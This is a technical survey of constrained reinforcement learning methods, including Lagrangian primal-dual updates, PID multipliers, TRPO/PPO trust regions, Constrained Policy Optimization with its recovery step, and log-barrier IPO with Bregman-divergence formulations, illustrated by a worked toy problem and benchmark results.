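# Barrier and Bregman-Divergence Methods for Safe Constrained Policy Optimisation

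## Cost budgets, barriers and Bregman divergences

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in each situation. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Reward alone is often a poor description of what the designer wants. A robot arm that assembles parts as fast as it can may damage itself or hurt someone nearby, and it is hard to combine speed and safety in one score. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget.

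Many methods eventually find such a policy, but it is harder to keep the cost within the budget while the policy is still learning. One family of methods attempts this with two tools from convex optimisation, barrier functions and Bregman divergences. Barrier functions rise or steepen without limit as the cost nears the budget. Bregman divergences are a class of directed distances into which a designer can build a barrier.

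### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P, a starting distribution μ, a discount factor γ below 1, a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a) and a cost budget b. In the convention of Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, the reward value of a policy π is

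V_r(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and the cost value V_c(π) is the same expression with c in place of r. The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average, so if every single cost lies between 0 and 1, V_c does too. The problem is to maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to explain everything here.

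The margin of a policy π is h(π) = b − V_c(π). A policy is feasible if its margin is zero or more, and strictly feasible if its margin is positive. Because V_c(π) is an expectation, a feasible policy may still incur a large cost in a single episode. Milosevic and colleagues list this among the limits of the framework, in which constraints on individual trajectories or states are harder to express.

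A toy problem with one state and two actions illustrates the later algebra. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. The policy is a single number p, the probability of the risky action, so V_r = p and V_c = p. With a budget of 0.3, the margin is 0.3 − p and the best feasible policy is p = 0.3.

### Linear in occupancies, non-convex in parameters

The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

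d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Written this way, both values are plain weighted sums, V_r = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) and V_c = Σ d(s, a) c(s, a). A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow equations, one for each state:

Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ · Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

These are linear as well. The left side is how often the policy is in s, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there. A CMDP over occupancy measures is therefore a linear programme, with a linear objective over a polytope and a budget that removes part of that polytope. A standard solver finds the optimal d, and dividing d(s, a) by the sum of d(s, ·) over actions gives the policy.

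This approach works for small problems with known transitions, but not for the problems people train neural networks to solve. In those problems, no one can list the states or write down P, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ. The map from θ to d is nonlinear, and the set of parameters that give feasible policies is generally non-convex.

The set of policies that meet a cost budget can be non-convex even without a neural network. Suppose an agent makes up to two decisions. A risky first action, taken with probability p₁, leads to a second decision, where a risky action, taken with probability p₂, costs 1. Nothing else has a cost and there is no discounting, so the expected cost is p₁p₂. With a budget of 0.3, the policies (p₁, p₂) = (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1) are both feasible, but the policy halfway between them, (0.65, 0.65), costs 0.42. Averaging their occupancy measures instead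 gives the policy (0.65, 0.46), which costs 0.3. An average of feasible occupancy measures is always feasible, which is why so much of the theory uses occupancies even though the algorithms have to work with parameters.

### Safe exploration, safe convergence and the Lagrange multiplier

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, distinguish two aims that the literature often conflates: safe exploration, which requires every policy used in training to be feasible, and safe convergence, which requires only the final policy to be feasible. A robot learning on a factory floor needs safe exploration. Safe convergence may be enough when training in a simulator or fine-tuning a language model before release. A natural measure of safe exploration is the cost regret, the sum over training of the amounts by which each policy exceeds the budget. Policies under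 budget add zero to this sum, so they cannot offset violations by other policies.

The most common approach to CMDPs aims at safe convergence. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 to form the Lagrangian V_r(π) + λ h(π). Training updates the policy to increase this expression and λ to decrease it, so λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. These methods are called primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable.

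Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the standard result supporting this idea in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. If some strictly feasible policy exists (the Slater condition), the optimal constrained policy and the optimal Lagrange multiplier form a saddle point, even though the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy. But that saddle point is hard to reach.

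In the toy problem the Lagrangian is p + λ(0.3 − p). The best response is p = 1 when λ is below 1 and p = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 all values of p are equally good, so no fixed multiplier singles out p = 0.3. Expecting one to do so is known in the literature as the scalarisation fallacy. If p and λ instead follow their gradients at the same small rate, p changes in proportion to 1 − λ and λ in proportion to p − 0.3, which are the equations of a frictionless oscillator. Starting from p = 0.1 and λ = 1, the pair circles the saddle point (0.3, 1) indefinitely at a distance of 0.2, so p swings between 0.1 and 0.5 and the policy spends half its training over budget. If the updates are simultaneous and have a finite size, the pair spirals outward. If λ starts at 0, with p again at 0.1, p reaches 1 while λ is still below 0.3.

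Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and integral controllers lag. In the toy problem, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after p does, when p has already come back down to 0.3. Stooke and colleagues observed the same 90-degree shift between cost and multiplier when training a simulated robot on a task with a cost limit of 200. In their equations, the damping term is the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Both curvatures are zero in the toy problem, so nothing damps the swings. They add damping by letting the multiplier respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated sum. This is the proportional-integral-derivative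 (PID) rule, which is also used in thermostats and cruise control.

PID multipliers help, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that they remain very sensitive to their tuning. Their own controller, which estimates disturbances and cancels them, cut the rate of violations by up to 74% on a standard set of benchmarks. It does this partly by starting its cost target at the current policy's cost and gradually lowering it to the budget, so it allows early violations by design.

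Convergence guarantees can also hide the problem. In the circling example, the average of p over a cycle is exactly the optimum, 0.3, while the cost regret grows indefinitely by about 0.064 per update. Ding and colleagues point out that many convergence results for primal-dual methods concern averages like this one. They designed two algorithms whose last policy provably approaches the optimum. One adds regularisation for both players, and the other updates each player using a prediction of the other's next move. If the constraint is tightened slightly, the last policy also provably satisfies the original constraint. This guarantee does not cover constraint violations by earlier policies.

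### Surrogates and trust regions

To keep every policy feasible, a method has to predict the cost of a candidate policy π′ before running it, using data from the current policy π.

The starting point is the advantage A_c(s, a): how much more discounted cost follows from taking action a in state s and then returning to π than from following π throughout. (These sums do not carry the factor 1 − γ.) An exact identity connects it to the change in value:

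V_c(π′) − V_c(π) = Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_c(s, a)

Here d′(s), the unknown part, is how often the new policy visits s. Replacing it with d(s), the frequency under the current policy, gives the surrogate advantage 𝔸_c(π′), which one can estimate from existing data. This surrogate agrees with the true change to first order in the policy's parameters. The reward has a surrogate 𝔸_r(π′) of the same form.

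Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded the error. It depends on how far the action probabilities of the two policies differ, averaged over the states that π visits. A usual measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q) for distributions p and q. If the average KL divergence between the policies is at most δ, then in the scaling used here

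V_c(π′) ≤ V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) + √(2δ) · γ ε_c / (1 − γ)

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any state. For the reward, the same argument gives a lower bound with the last term subtracted. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference in probabilities by the square root of half the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality holds with the two policies in either order, and so does the guarantee, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in applying the reward version to the training of language models.

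With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 14 ε_c. If per-step costs lie between 0 and 1, so does V_c, and the bound is vacuous once ε_c exceeds about 0.07. The bound justifies the surrogate in the limit of small steps, since ε_c also shrinks as π′ approaches π, but it guarantees little about any particular update at the step sizes people use.

The practical lesson is to stay close to the current policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began from a related bound on the reward, with the largest KL divergence over all states as a penalty. The penalised surrogate equals the true value at the current policy and never exceeds it elsewhere, so any step that raises it raises the true value at least as much. With the penalty weight the theory prescribes, however, the steps are tiny. Their algorithm, TRPO, swaps the penalty for a hard limit and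 the maximum for an average:

maximise 𝔸_r(π′) subject to average KL(π, π′) ≤ δ

The policies that satisfy the limit form the trust region. To compute the update, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a linear function and the KL divergence by a quadratic. The quadratic's matrix G is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. The solution moves θ along the natural policy gradient, G⁻¹∇V_r, with a step length that fits the trust region. A line search then shortens the step if the approximations allowed too large a step.

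In the toy problem, let θ be the log-odds of the risky action. The ordinary gradient and the Fisher information are both p(1 − p), which is close to zero near p = 0 or p = 1. The natural gradient is their ratio, so it is 1 everywhere and θ changes at a constant rate.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) drops the matrix. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip the ratio of new to old probability for each sampled action, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio past these limits does not improve the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at these limits scored 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. The method is simple, but clipping only removes the incentive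 to move the ratio past the limits and does not prevent it from moving there. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region.

None of this involves the budget, so a policy close to a feasible one can still be infeasible. At p = 0.29 the toy policy is feasible, but a KL trust region of radius 0.01 around it reaches up to about p = 0.36. Under PPO, the term for the risky action stops pushing p upwards at 0.348 and the term for the safe action at 0.432. Estimation error plays no part, because with a single state the visiting frequencies cannot change and the surrogate is exact. One remedy, used by Achiam and colleagues in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is to add the budget to the update as a second constraint, V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) ≤ b.

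### The log barrier and the central path

Interior-point methods, a standard way of solving linear programmes, handle constraints differently. They add to the objective a function that falls to minus infinity at the boundary. For a CMDP with one budget, the logarithmic version is

maximise V_r(π) + η log h(π)

with a barrier weight η > 0. Far inside the budget the logarithm is nearly flat and the reward dominates. As the margin shrinks to zero, the logarithm overwhelms any reward.

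In the toy problem the objective is p + η log(0.3 − p). Its derivative is 1 − η/(0.3 − p), which is zero when 0.3 − p = η. The second derivative is negative, so for η below 0.3 the maximum lies at

p = 0.3 − η

The policy's reward is exactly η below the true optimum. This gap is the barrier bias. More training does not remove it, because the policy is already optimal for the barrier objective, which differs slightly from the original one.

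In the barrier's derivative, η/h takes the place of the multiplier λ, and at the optimum it equals 1, the correct value for λ. Because η/h depends only on the current margin and not on past violations, it avoids the lag that made the multiplier oscillate. A toy policy that starts inside the budget and follows the barrier gradient in small steps moves smoothly to 0.3 − η and stays there.

The classical way to remove the bias is to shrink η gradually. Under mild conditions, a linear programme has a single barrier optimum for each positive weight. *Simplex Initialization* (2021), a survey of how to start linear-programming solvers, defines the central path as the set of these optima over all positive weights. In the toy problem, the path is the segment p = 0.3 − η, which approaches 0.3 as η falls to zero. The remaining error along the path is known in advance. *Matrix balancing based interior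 point methods for point set matching problems* (2022) derives a gap equal to the barrier weight times the number of constraints under the barrier, and the toy result is the case of one constraint. The basic method in *Interior point methods can exploit structure of convex piecewise linear functions* (2021) starts well away from the boundary, then repeatedly reduces the weight, chooses a direction, and picks a step length that keeps every constrained quantity strictly positive.

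Two parts of that recipe are hard to carry over to reinforcement learning. The first is the choice of step length. With η = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the barrier derivative is 0.5, and a step of 0.3 times that lands on p = 0.35, past the point p = 0.3 where the barrier is infinite. An interior-point solver can compute the margin at the new point and shorten the step, but a learning algorithm has only an estimate of that margin from samples of the old policy.

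The other problem is the starting point. At p = 0.6 the margin is −0.3, and log(−0.3) is undefined, but the formula for the derivative still gives a positive value, 1 + η/0.3. Code that evaluated it without checking the sign of the margin would push the policy further over budget. A randomly initialised network may well begin in this position. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues criticised log-barrier reinforcement learning because its solutions are suboptimal, the barrier strength needs tuning, and the methods usually assume an initially feasible policy, an assumption that random initialisation and noisy cost estimates can both violate.

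### Bregman divergences

Adding a barrier to the objective changes what the policy optimises. The barrier could instead go into the distance measure that defines the trust region, which would leave the objective unchanged. Bregman divergences are the class of distances that make this possible.

Take a strictly convex, differentiable function φ, the mirror function. The Bregman divergence from y to x is the gap at x between φ and its tangent drawn at y:

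D(x‖y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y) · (x − y)

A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative. If φ is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when x = y. Choosing φ(x) = ‖x‖² gives the squared distance ‖x − y‖², and choosing the negative entropy, φ(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ, gives the KL divergence between probability distributions.

Unlike squared distance, most Bregman divergences change when their two arguments are swapped. The KL divergence between toy policies with p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 is 0.116 with the first policy as x and 0.154 with the second as x.

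The shape of the mirror function determines where the divergence is large. The slope of x log x becomes infinitely steep as x approaches zero, so the KL divergence from a policy that uses an action to a second policy grows without limit as the second policy's probability of that action approaches zero. A KL trust region of finite radius therefore never contains a policy that gives such an action zero probability, which means it already has a barrier at the edge of the set of probability distributions.

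TRPO's distance is an average of KL divergences over states, and it isn't obvious that such an average is a Bregman divergence of anything. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is. The space is that of occupancy measures, and the mirror function is the negative conditional entropy

Φ(d) = Σ d(s, a) log π(a | s), where π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′)

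Its Bregman divergence is Σ_s d₁(s) · KL(π₁(· | s), π₂(· | s)), the KL divergence between the two policies at each state, weighted by how often the first policy visits that state. Neu and colleagues worked with long-run average reward and state that the theory extends to discounted occupancy measures.

The result identifies TRPO as an approximate form of mirror descent, a general method that improves an objective while penalising movement, as measured by a Bregman divergence. TRPO is approximate because it ignores the new policy's effect on which states are visited. When a penalty replaces the hard limit, the update has a closed-form solution in which each new action probability is proportional to the old one times exp(α A_r(s, a)), where α is a step size. Neu and colleagues use this to show that, for problems without a budget, the exact algorithm converges to the optimal policy, a stronger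 claim than the steady improvement that the original TRPO paper proved. On the toy problem, the two advantages always differ by 1, so each update multiplies the odds of the risky action by e^α. With α = 0.5, the probability p of that action rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.33, crossing the budget on the third update on its way to p = 1.

The margin is linear in the occupancy measure, so a convex function of the margin is also convex in the occupancy measure. Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO) adds such a function to Φ to get another Bregman divergence, one with a barrier at the budget.

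A budget can thus enter an update as an explicit constraint, as a barrier in the objective or as part of the distance. All three are easy to state when the margin is known and positive, but in training the margin is an estimate and may be negative from the first update. We therefore ask how each method keeps the margin positive from one policy to the next, and what it does with a policy that starts at p = 0.6.

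## Constrained Policy Optimization and its recovery step

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds the budget as a constraint on the trust-region update. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that guarantees near-feasibility at each iteration. It uses no barrier and has an explicit rule for policies that are already over budget. The barrier methods are largely a response to how CPO behaves in practice.

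### Deriving the update

Achiam and colleagues start from an update that is safe in theory. Their error bound gives an upper limit on the true cost of a candidate policy, so an update can require that upper limit to fit within the budget:

maximise 𝔸_r(π′) − C_r √K subject to V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) + C_c √K ≤ b

Here K is the average KL divergence between π′ and π, and the coefficients C_r and C_c are √2 · γε/(1 − γ), with the ε of the reward or of the cost. From a feasible start this update never lowers the true reward and never breaks the true budget. It always has a solution, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the constraint. But its steps are tiny, like those of the penalised update behind TRPO, and CPO makes the same swap to a hard limit on K:

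maximise 𝔸_r(π′) subject to V_c(π) + 𝔸_c(π′) ≤ b and K ≤ δ

CPO solves this with TRPO's approximations, and linearises the cost as well. Let x be the change in θ, g_r and g_c the gradients of V_r and V_c, and G the Fisher information matrix. The problem becomes

maximise g_r · x subject to g_c · x ≤ h and ½ xᵀGx ≤ δ

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current policy. The budget constraint's boundary is a plane, and x must stay on the lower-cost side.

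The problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, but its dual has only two. Attach a multiplier λ to the budget and a multiplier κ to the trust region. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = (1/κ) G⁻¹(g_r − λ g_c)

This is a natural-gradient step on the reward minus λ times the cost. Substituting it back leaves a small problem in κ and λ, both non-negative:

minimise (q − 2λr + λ²s) / (2κ) + λh + κδ

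where q = g_rᵀG⁻¹g_r, r = g_rᵀG⁻¹g_c and s = g_cᵀG⁻¹g_c are plain numbers. With a single budget the solution has a closed form. The expensive part is computing G⁻¹g_r and G⁻¹g_c, which CPO does approximately with the conjugate gradient method, so it never has to invert G.

The multiplier λ weights cost against reward, as in the Lagrangian methods, but CPO computes it from scratch at each update, so it does not lag behind the violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO with a learned multiplier, but harder to implement.

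### The cases the solver meets

The point on the budget plane closest to the current policy is x = (h/s) G⁻¹g_c, and its quadratic KL divergence is h²/(2s). The plane therefore meets the trust region only if |h| ≤ √(2δs), where √(2δs) is the largest change in cost that one update can make under the linear model.

| Margin | Trust region | Update |
|---|---|---|
| h > √(2δs) | entirely within budget | the TRPO step, x = √(2δ/q) G⁻¹g_r |
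| between −√(2δs) and √(2δs) | cut by the budget plane | the TRPO step if it is within budget, otherwise a step to the plane |
| h < −√(2δs) | entirely over budget | the recovery step |

When the plane cuts the trust region and the TRPO step would cross it, the best point lies where the plane meets the surface of the ellipsoid. The multipliers there are

κ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − h²/s) ) and λ = (r − κh)/s

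If CPO predicts that some point in the trust region is feasible, it moves to the feasible point with the most reward and needs no special recovery, even if the current policy is slightly over budget.

In the toy problem, g_r, g_c and G all equal p(1 − p). With δ = 0.01 and a starting value of p = 0.1, the budget does not limit the first three updates, which are full TRPO steps that take p to 0.15, 0.21 and 0.27. The margin is then 0.028, and one update can change the cost by up to 0.063, so the plane cuts the trust region. The next update brings the linearised cost to exactly 0.3, but the actual cost is 0.301 because p is not a linear function of θ.

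A backtracking line search is meant to catch such errors. It evaluates the surrogates and the KL divergence at the proposed policy, without linearising them, and shortens the step until they meet its acceptance rules. The toy surrogate is exact, so the search rejects 0.301, and a step one fifth shorter gives 0.295. The acceptance rules vary between implementations. OmniSafe, a software library that includes the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, accepts a KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. If the policy starts within budget, the surrogate cost may rise by at most the margin and the surrogate reward must not fall. If the policy starts over budget, the surrogate cost must not rise, but the surrogate reward may fall.

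### The recovery step

If the whole trust region is over budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step

x = −√(2δ/s) G⁻¹g_c

The recovery step moves to the point in the trust region with the lowest predicted cost. It is the TRPO step with the negative of the cost in place of the reward, followed by the usual line search. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction as a limiting case. As a policy's violation grows, the feasible part of the trust region shrinks to this point before vanishing. The formula handles only one budget, which was enough for their experiments.

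From p = 0.6, where the log barrier is undefined, full recovery steps take the toy policy to 0.53, 0.46, 0.39 and 0.32. The budget of 0.3 is then close enough to reach in one step, so the ordinary solver takes over and brings the policy to 0.3004. Recovery adds about 0.8 to the cost regret, nearly all of it unavoidable with steps of this size.

CPO can end recovery too early. It resumes maximising reward as soon as the trust region contains a point that is feasible under the linear model, which can happen while the policy is still over budget. It then moves towards the constraint boundary, where there is no safety margin. C-TRPO adds hysteresis to its recovery rule, so recovery continues until the cost reaches a stricter level.

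### The worst-case violation of one update

If π′ solves the surrogate problem exactly, the bound from the theory of surrogates gives

V_c(π′) ≤ b + √(2δ) · γ ε_c / (1 − γ)

The first term is b because the surrogate constraint has already limited the predicted cost to the budget. The rest is an allowance for the surrogate's error. It grows with the step size through √(2δ), so halving it requires dividing the trust-region radius δ by four. The factor γ/(1 − γ) reflects how long a changed action can affect which states follow. The last factor, the largest average cost advantage ε_c, is zero if the new policy's actions are on average as costly as the old policy's in every state.

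The bound limits each policy's cost relative to the budget, not to the previous policy's cost, so the allowance does not accumulate from one update to the next. The bound is loose, like the surrogate bound it relies on. With the original experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the allowance is about 5,600 ε_c in the paper's units, where costs are discounted sums without the factor 1 − γ. The largest limit in those experiments was 10, so an ε_c of only 0.002 makes the guaranteed ceiling more than twice that limit.

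The bound also doesn't account for errors from sampling or from the linear and quadratic approximations, and it doesn't apply to recovery steps. The corresponding bound on lost reward assumes that the current policy is feasible, so it fails when that policy violates a constraint.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is outside a strip much narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples for reward and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid. The cost limits in Circle were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the other two. In Gather they were 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant.

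CPO brought the constrained cost close to its limit in all five combinations and tracked it almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limits, so the limits did conflict with the reward. A primal-dual baseline with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but was unreliable during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost spiked around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could substantially reduce its reward.

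A fixed penalty weight was no easier to set. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 produced policies with very large costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

In every task except Point-Gather, CPO constrained the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state in the next 5 to 20 steps. This "cost shaping" overstates the cost, which adds a safety buffer. The main comparison plots the shaped cost. In a separate test on the true cost, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, and CPO without shaping was still close to the limit.

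### Why CPO still drifts over the budget

*CSPO* (2026) describes CPO's update as a natural-gradient step that "enforces feasibility at each iteration". This is true of the linearised problem, but measured costs often exceed the limit.

The clearest evidence comes from Safety Gym, a benchmark that CPO's first author helped to build. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a set of 18 constrained tasks in which simulated robots move through cluttered spaces. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and scaled the results so that PPO without constraints scores 1. Averaged over all the tasks, CPO's excess over the limit was 0.59, compared with 0.02 for TRPO and 0.03 for PPO with Lagrange multipliers. CPO's return was much higher, at 0.78 against 0.33 and 0.24, but its policies broke the limit. On the six tasks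 with a four-legged robot, its excess was 1.07, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those previously used to test CPO. They also left out cost shaping, which makes the comparison with the 2017 results less direct. However, this omission is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because CPO depended little on shaping in the original tasks. In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted the move to PID Lagrangian methods.

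CPO also exceeded the cost limit in later comparisons. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that it did so in all four of its tasks. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), CPO learned a safe policy for a humanoid in the Circle task but went well over the limit on a simulated ant. That paper attributes the problem to CPO's linear and quadratic approximations and argues that they do more harm in large, complex control problems. Milosevic and colleagues trained CPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a related benchmark, for 10 million steps each. Its final policies were over the limit on average, and its cost regret ranged from 117 on the easiest task to 6,067 on the worst.

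Milosevic and colleagues, whose C-TRPO approaches CPO as the barrier strength β falls to zero, give two reasons for the overshoot. The first is that the budget affects the update only when the boundary is close enough to reach in one update. Until then CPO takes the same steps as TRPO, even when they lead straight towards the boundary, as it did with the toy policy between 0.10 and 0.27.

The other is noise in the cost estimates. At the boundary, CPO targets an estimated cost of exactly b, so any underestimate puts the next policy over budget. If the errors are symmetric, this happens about half the time. In the toy problem at p = 0.3, an estimate from 1,000 sampled actions has a standard error of 0.014. An underestimate of that size puts the next policy at about 0.314. The line search cannot detect the error because it uses the same sample.

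The 2017 experiments showed that CPO is sensitive to these estimates. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to change a setting of the advantage estimator for costs, because with the usual setting it greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, which led to unsafe steps. The errors may also be systematic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses cost estimates that are too low. Its version of CPO keeps the same update but uses a corrected cost advantage.

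CPO can still reduce constraint violations. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), a simulated hand had to move an object without breaking a boundary constraint. At all three constraint strengths, CPO had fewer violations than TRPO, whether or not TRPO's reward included a cost penalty, but it learned more slowly. After training, all the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time, and CPO's still had the fewest violations.

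One remedy is to give CPO a smaller budget than the real one. *AutoCost* (2023) tried negative limits, which no policy can meet when costs are never negative. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost much of its reward because it then updated the policy using only the cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that CPO also often ends up with low cost but poor task performance when the real budget is zero.

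## Adding a log barrier to the objective: IPO and its smoothed successors

Under CPO, the budget has no effect on the policy until a single update could break it. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) makes the budget count from the start by putting it in the objective. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, took PPO's clipped objective, written L(θ) below, and added a log barrier for each of the m budgets:

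maximise L(θ) + (1/t) · Σᵢ log hᵢ(θ)

The constant t is the inverse of the barrier weight η, so t = 20 means η = 0.05. The gradient is

∇L(θ) − Σᵢ (η/hᵢ) ∇V_c,i(θ)

with η/hᵢ as the multiplier for each budget. In each iteration, IPO runs the current policy, estimates advantages and costs from the data, and follows this gradient with an ordinary optimiser. It needs no Fisher matrix and no dual problem, and an extra budget only adds a term to the sum.

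Raising t brings the log barrier closer to the ideal penalty, which is zero within the budget and infinite outside it. Liu and colleagues found that a larger t gives more reward and more constraint cost but slower convergence. Because reward and cost both rise with t, they suggest finding t by binary search, starting from a large value such as the highest discounted return. But each trial is a training run, and the search starts where the constraint cost is highest. The search should be unnecessary if the optimiser finds the barrier optimum, which is within the budget for every t. Yet some values of t turn out to be infeasible, which suggests that step sizes and estimation errors carry the policy over the boundary.

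### The bound on lost reward

Liu and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum loses at most m/t of the objective compared with the best feasible policy. The proof starts from the optimum θ* of the barrier problem, where every margin is positive and the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ*) + Σᵢ (1 / (t hᵢ)) ∇hᵢ(θ*) = 0

Now set λᵢ = 1/(t hᵢ(θ*)). The equation becomes the condition for the Lagrangian L + Σ λᵢhᵢ to have zero gradient at θ*, and Liu and colleagues conclude that θ* maximises this Lagrangian. Each product λᵢhᵢ equals 1/t, so the Lagrangian's value there is

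L(θ*) + m/t

The maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best feasible value of L, because every term λᵢhᵢ is nonnegative at a feasible policy. The best feasible value is therefore at most L(θ*) + m/t.

The toy problem, whose barrier optimum is η below the true one, meets this bound exactly. The bound is loose, however, at t = 2, where the barrier is so strong that the best policy is p = 0 and the loss is 0.3 against a bound of 0.5.

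The proof's weak step is concluding that θ* maximises the Lagrangian, because a zero gradient guarantees a maximum only if the function is concave. The Lagrangian is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network. The proof does hold over occupancy measures if V_r replaces L, because V_r and the margins are linear in the occupancy measure, which makes the Lagrangian concave.

Suppose a network has a single weight and, as the weight grows, p rises to 0.1, dips, and then rises towards 1. The barrier objective has a local maximum at p = 0.1, where training can stop. With t = 20, the proof's multiplier is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The Lagrangian p + 0.25(0.3 − p) is 0.15 at p = 0.1 but 0.825 at p = 1, so the policy at p = 0.1 does not maximise it. The lost reward is 0.2, four times the 0.05 that the theorem allows.

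The theorem also covers only one update, because L is the surrogate for that update. It compares two solutions of the update's problem, not two final policies, and IPO takes only some gradient steps towards the solution. The theorem also doesn't limit the cost of the policies along the way, and IPO has no rule for shortening steps near the boundary, unlike the log-barrier method in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023).

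### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and a primal-dual method on three simulated tasks, using ten random seeds per experiment. For Point-Gather and Point-Circle, they used the cost limits from the original CPO experiments, 0.1 and 5 respectively. In the third task, HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot had to run without exceeding a set speed, and the cost limit was 50.

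IPO earned more reward than CPO with a lower constraint cost, although CPO converged faster. The primal-dual method used the same clipped objective as IPO, but its results depended heavily on its settings. In Point-Gather it matched IPO's final policy but varied much more during training, and in Point-Circle it performed worst. In HalfCheetah-Safe it kept the constraint cost under the limit but earned the least reward.

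Further tests showed that the barrier extends easily to other constraints. IPO met limits on the average cost per step in three tasks. In a version of Point-Gather with two kinds of hazard, it satisfied a separate limit on each, in all three combinations tried. It still found a satisfactory policy when Liu and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.5 to the robot's actions.

The most interesting test raised the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 bombs to 1. A randomly initialised policy collected about 0.8, so training started within the limit. The number of bombs collected then rose to about 1 under CPO and fell to about 0.25 under IPO. Both earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained algorithms they build on, TRPO for CPO and PPO for IPO.

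Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that CPO always pushes its cost to the threshold. However, CPO's update ignores cost until the boundary is within reach; it does not reward a higher cost. A robot that moves faster to collect apples may simply hit more bombs until its cost reaches the limit. Part of the difference may also come from the methods' different base algorithms.

The barrier term increases as cost falls, even far inside the budget. At the barrier optimum, η/h equals the reward gained per extra unit of cost. The margin h is therefore small when extra cost would add a lot of reward, but can be large, with little reward lost, when it would add almost none. IPO's low cost in the loosened test thus looks like a merit, since IPO gave up little or no reward for it. In the toy problem, where each unit of cost adds a unit of reward, the same push towards lower cost is purely barrier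 bias.

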